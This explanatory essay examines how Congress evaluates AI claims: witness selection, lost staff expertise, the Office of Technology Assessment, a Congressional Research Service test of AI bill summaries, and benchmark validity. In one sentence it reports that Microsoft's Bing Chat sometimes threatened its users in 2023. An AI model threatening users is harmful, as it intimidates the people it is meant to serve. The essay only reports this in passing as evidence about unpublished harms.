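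The majority party usually chooses most of the witnesses at a hearing. The US House of Representatives' record of an Oversight hearing on June 5, 2025 lists five, two of whom had founded companies. Only one of the five, the security expert Bruce Schneier, appears as a minority witness.

Opposing witnesses do not necessarily check each other's facts. At a House hearing on climate science in 2017, three witnesses disputed the scientific consensus. A Democratic staff member told the Brennan Center that the party had decided to respond with "the loudest and most prolific person we can think of". A witness picked for those qualities will attack the other side's conclusions but may never have read the technical report behind a particular number. Members who hear opposing witnesses disagree cannot easily tell a factual error from a political difference.

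Members also have little time to challenge a score. Doing so uses up part of their five minutes for questions, and they may learn only that the details are in an appendix.

Errors tend to stay in the record because people who speak in the House cannot change the substance of what they said. Senators can send written questions after a hearing, and the answers go into the record, but someone has to notice the mistake first. In probably the most determined attempt to get a correction, scientists wrote to Ursula von der Leyen about her AI forecast, which was then reinterpreted rather than retracted.

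### Too few people to look things up

According to the Brennan Center, only 2% of congressional staff have PhDs, and the staff of the House Science Committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. The nonpartisan agencies that support Congress also shrank from 1994 to 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, lost almost 35% of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) lost more than 27%. In a 2016 survey, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

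Someone without a PhD can compare an olympiad score with the medal thresholds, but only if they have time to look the thresholds up and suspect that they should. Hammond, who runs AI policy at a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

Companies readily offer lawmakers help. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many issues besides AI. AI tools have also added to Congress's workload. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) relays a Politico report that members now send the House's expert bill drafters so much poor AI-written text that fixing it may take longer than starting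 from scratch.

Congress has funded technology on the basis of unchecked claims before. Between 2005 and 2011, it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the border. In 2007, Congress received written testimony that the system would use "proven technology". Signs of technical trouble were visible that year, but the Brennan Center found no indication that anyone raised them during congressional oversight. The government cancelled the programme in 2011 because it did not work properly.

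### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own staff to judge such promises at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports before it closed in 1995. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. For each study, staff brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, then wrote a report that set out options without recommending one.

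The Office of Technology Assessment took years to win both parties' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how, by 1977, the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped hiring staff and picking advisory panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept the office out of partisan disputes. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and it refused. Anyone checking AI companies' claims would need the same independence, because the companies promote their technology and hold most of the information about it, as the Pentagon did with missile defence.

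Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Erica Goldman, who wrote the Federation's article, thinks the underlying reason was that too few members used it. The two explanations are compatible, since low use would have made the office easier to cut.

Members of Congress have tried many times to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. House Democrats proposed $6 million for it in 2019 (Cahlink, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, 2019). Thirty-four representatives requested the same amount in May 2025, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. On October 29, 2026, five House members from both parties introduced another bill to revive it (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

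One of the five, Jay Obernolte, chaired the hearing a month later at which Tao asked Congress to restore the office, a request Obernolte already supported. Tao wanted legislators to get advice on AI from scientists and mathematicians "serving the public interest", and called the office "one way" to arrange it.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) makes the fullest case for restoring the Office of Technology Assessment. Think tanks and academics sent the letter to congressional leaders on November 19. They argue that Congress depends on the parties it is supposed to check, and they list the reliability of safety evaluations among the technical facts it has to judge. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could restart the office just by funding it. The signatories ask for $20 million. The office's last full year cost $48 million in today's dollars, about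 the same as the four companies spent on lobbying in 2025. In Germany, where parliament kept its equivalent office, researchers published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release.

There is a reasonable case against setting up a new agency. GAO already has a science and technology team, which grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* proposes making that team permanent, which would avoid the need for a new agency. Zach Graves, who signed the coalition's letter, has estimated that a modern equivalent of the old office would cost closer to $100 million a year. It would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who also signed the letter and calls the GAO team "better than nothing", concedes that a new office would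 not attract people at the cutting edge, but says its staff would still know far more than the average legislator.

A new office would help with some kinds of error more than others. A staff member could have caught the gold medal mistake in half an hour by checking OpenAI's announcement. Catching such mistakes doesn't require a new agency, but Congress does need someone whose job is to check claims and who can respond before they spread. The old office's studies were often too slow for this. The coalition wants answers within weeks, which would be soon enough to inform a bill but too late to correct a claim during a hearing. No congressional office could have checked the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report unless it had a right to see it.

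Trust is the best argument for checking claims inside Congress. The Brennan Center cites a study in which staff from both parties trusted the support agencies, and even the most ideological staff trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. A correction from an agency that both parties use is harder to dismiss than one from a rival party's witness.

### Government testers

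Government testing bodies can produce new test results, while either party's witnesses or a congressional office can only cite existing ones. These bodies also have no product to sell. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain have both reported weaknesses in models that the developers might have been slow to disclose. The British institute can also pay more than the usual civil service limits, so it can compete for specialists better than most public bodies.

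These testers are independent of the companies, but not of their governments. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used CAISI's DeepSeek results to warn against Chinese models. Both bodies belong to the executive branch, which decides what to test and what to release. The coalition says that executive agencies in general can draw on national laboratories and intelligence services, while Congress "relies on what they choose to tell it".

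Legislators have also considered outside auditors. In June 2026, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan published a draft bill, *The Great American AI Act*, under which licensed organisations would audit frontier developers' compliance and judge how well they manage catastrophic risks. Such audits could give Congress better evidence, but the auditors would assess a company's safety practices, not what its executives tell a committee.

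### Three thousand bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service has run its own test of AI on a job Congress needs done, writing the summaries that accompany bills on Congress.gov. The twelve analysts who write them cannot keep up, so thousands of bills have late summaries or none. On June 25, 2026, the service's director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration how the AI had performed.

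The service had tried six AI products on about 1,000 bills and had staff review some 3,000 summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3% of them met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Donfried explained that summarizing a bill is harder than condensing a text because the summary has to cover both what the bill does and how it would change existing law.

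This is better evidence about a specific job than GPQA or a bar exam could provide. The bills were real, the reviewers were the people who normally do the work, and a result passed if Congress could publish it, so nobody had to infer an ability such as "reasoning" from the score.

A summary that failed on relevance alone would count the same as one full of inventions, so the low figure does not mean that 97% of the summaries were inaccurate. If a model met each of the four standards 40% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, it would meet all four in only 2.6% of its summaries (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). In practice the failures probably overlap, but without separate scores for each standard, nobody outside the service can tell which one the summaries failed most often. Donfried also gave no figure for how many first drafts by human analysts would pass.

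The age of the products matters even more. Accounts of the hearing describe testing over two years or products released over two years, but *Mix and Match*, from First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, cites Donfried's written testimony that the tests took place in fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. That fits Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress*, which reported in March 2024 that the service was working on five models for summaries.

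In the accounts of the hearing, Donfried did not name the six products, but they were free versions of popular platforms. ChatGPT may have been one of them. Its free version ran on GPT-3.5, which had failed the bar exam, for more than half of that fiscal year. First Branch Forecast also noted that the service had not explained how it ran the tests. There were 3,000 summaries of 1,000 bills, or about three per bill, so not every product summarised every bill.

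Members nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general. According to FedScoop, they were "stunned", and Representative Julie Johnson said the result showed that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security of the accuracy of AI". This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it was about two years old. Witnesses often leave out the test conditions when they cite impressive scores, and here the same omission made AI look worse than it may now be. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year to hire five specialists and get access to better models. The poor result supported that request, although the backlog alone would have supported it too.

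The service has since looked for smaller tasks for AI, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor so analysts can start with those. When Stephanie Bice asked about building a custom model, Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that the service was first breaking the job into steps. It plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027. If it uses the same bills and reviewers' standards, and reports the four scores separately, Congress will have a rare measurement of how much AI has improved at one of Congress's own jobs.

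### How people who choose models use scores

Organisations that use AI have had to work out how much they can learn from a benchmark score. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. They included academics, industry researchers, product staff and policy analysts. The interviewers followed a common set of questions but could pursue whatever came up.

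People in research, product development and policy were all comfortable using benchmarks to compare one model with another. Academics generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress, but people in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, even when their own organisation had built them. They complained that the benchmarks had unclear goals and did not resemble the work the model would do.

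Scores were more useful for rejecting models than for choosing them, because a model that fails easy questions about contracts will probably fail at harder legal work, while one that passes may still fail at that work. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Speakers at hearings have nonetheless often treated a high score as proof that a model can do the job.

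A sample of nineteen people is too small to show how common these views are. Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through social media and referrals from participants, and they acknowledge that the sample was heavily skewed by gender. People who agree to a long interview about benchmarks may also have stronger complaints than most. The interviews are better evidence of why practitioners distrust scores than of how many do. An earlier study that Hardy and colleagues cite offers some outside support for these views. It found that none of five AI tools in a US hospital met the expectations created by their measured accuracy.

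Practitioners can test a model on their own work, as the Congressional Research Service did, but a senator who hears a score in testimony cannot do so on the spot. Hardy and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers document how others should and should not interpret the results. The senator's staff could then check the testimony against that documentation.

### Who has to prove what

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that before developers deploy an AI system in a critical area such as healthcare, the government should require them to state which capability claims their tests support and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims. Two of the four researchers, Reuel and Koyejo, also worked on the interview study, so the two works don't support the idea independently.

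The proposal's main strength is that it gives the work to the companies, which have the information. A company with a high GPQA score would have to write that the score supports a claim about multiple-choice questions in three sciences, and produce further evidence to claim more. If its chief executive later told a committee that the model reasoned like a scientist, anyone could compare the two statements. The requirement would take little extra work for a company that has already run the tests. It also addresses both risks that Salaudeen and colleagues warn about, which are that invalid tests can make unsafe systems look safe and can lead governments to restrict safe ones.

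The proposal would cover developers before deployment, not witnesses. Committees already require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants, and they could extend the proposal's idea by also asking witnesses to name in their written testimony the test behind each score, its date and its conditions.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises concerns about governments demanding too much proof before they regulate. It argues that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. The paper does not oppose the use of evidence.

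Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Casper and colleagues cite a review of safety benchmarks which found that many mostly tracked a model's general capability. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a disaster will not happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

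Casper and colleagues also show that calls for more evidence can be a way to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They print this beside a 1990 argument against climate action and a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed a California AI bill. They black out the subjects and invite readers to guess which passage is which, and the passages are hard to tell apart.

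But the cases differ, despite the similar wording. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas senators who heard about AI and biological weapons in 2023 had no controlled studies to go on, and the first such studies were inconclusive. Telling whether a demand for evidence is a delaying tactic or a fair objection requires looking at the evidence in each case.

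Casper and colleagues single out one article for stronger criticism, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). Five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the original version did not disclose. That is a good reason to read it carefully, but it does not refute the argument. The article proposes a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which would allow lighter rules now.

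The two sides agree most on this point. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks. They argue that delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence is self-defeating, because those rules produce the evidence. A requirement for developers to explain their tests would be one such rule. Both sides also regard benchmarks as poor substitutes for studying what AI does in the real world, and neither wants companies to decide alone what outsiders can see.

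They could still disagree about claims of danger. "This model can help a novice grow a virus" is a capability claim, just as "this model reasons at graduate level" is. A company could truthfully say that no valid test supports the claim about viruses, and a government that held every claim to the same standard might then do nothing. Casper and colleagues would see the missing test as a reason to require one. Such a test takes time, and even the laboratory trial with novices could easily have missed a real effect.

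The standard of proof should therefore depend on what a government plans to do with the claim. Weak evidence can be enough to require a company to run a test or report an incident, because doing so costs little if the fear turns out to be unfounded. Blocking a model's release calls for stronger evidence, because it can cost the company a great deal and deprive users of something useful. Salaudeen and colleagues do not say how much evidence would be enough, and legislators would find that decision the hardest to leave to anyone else.
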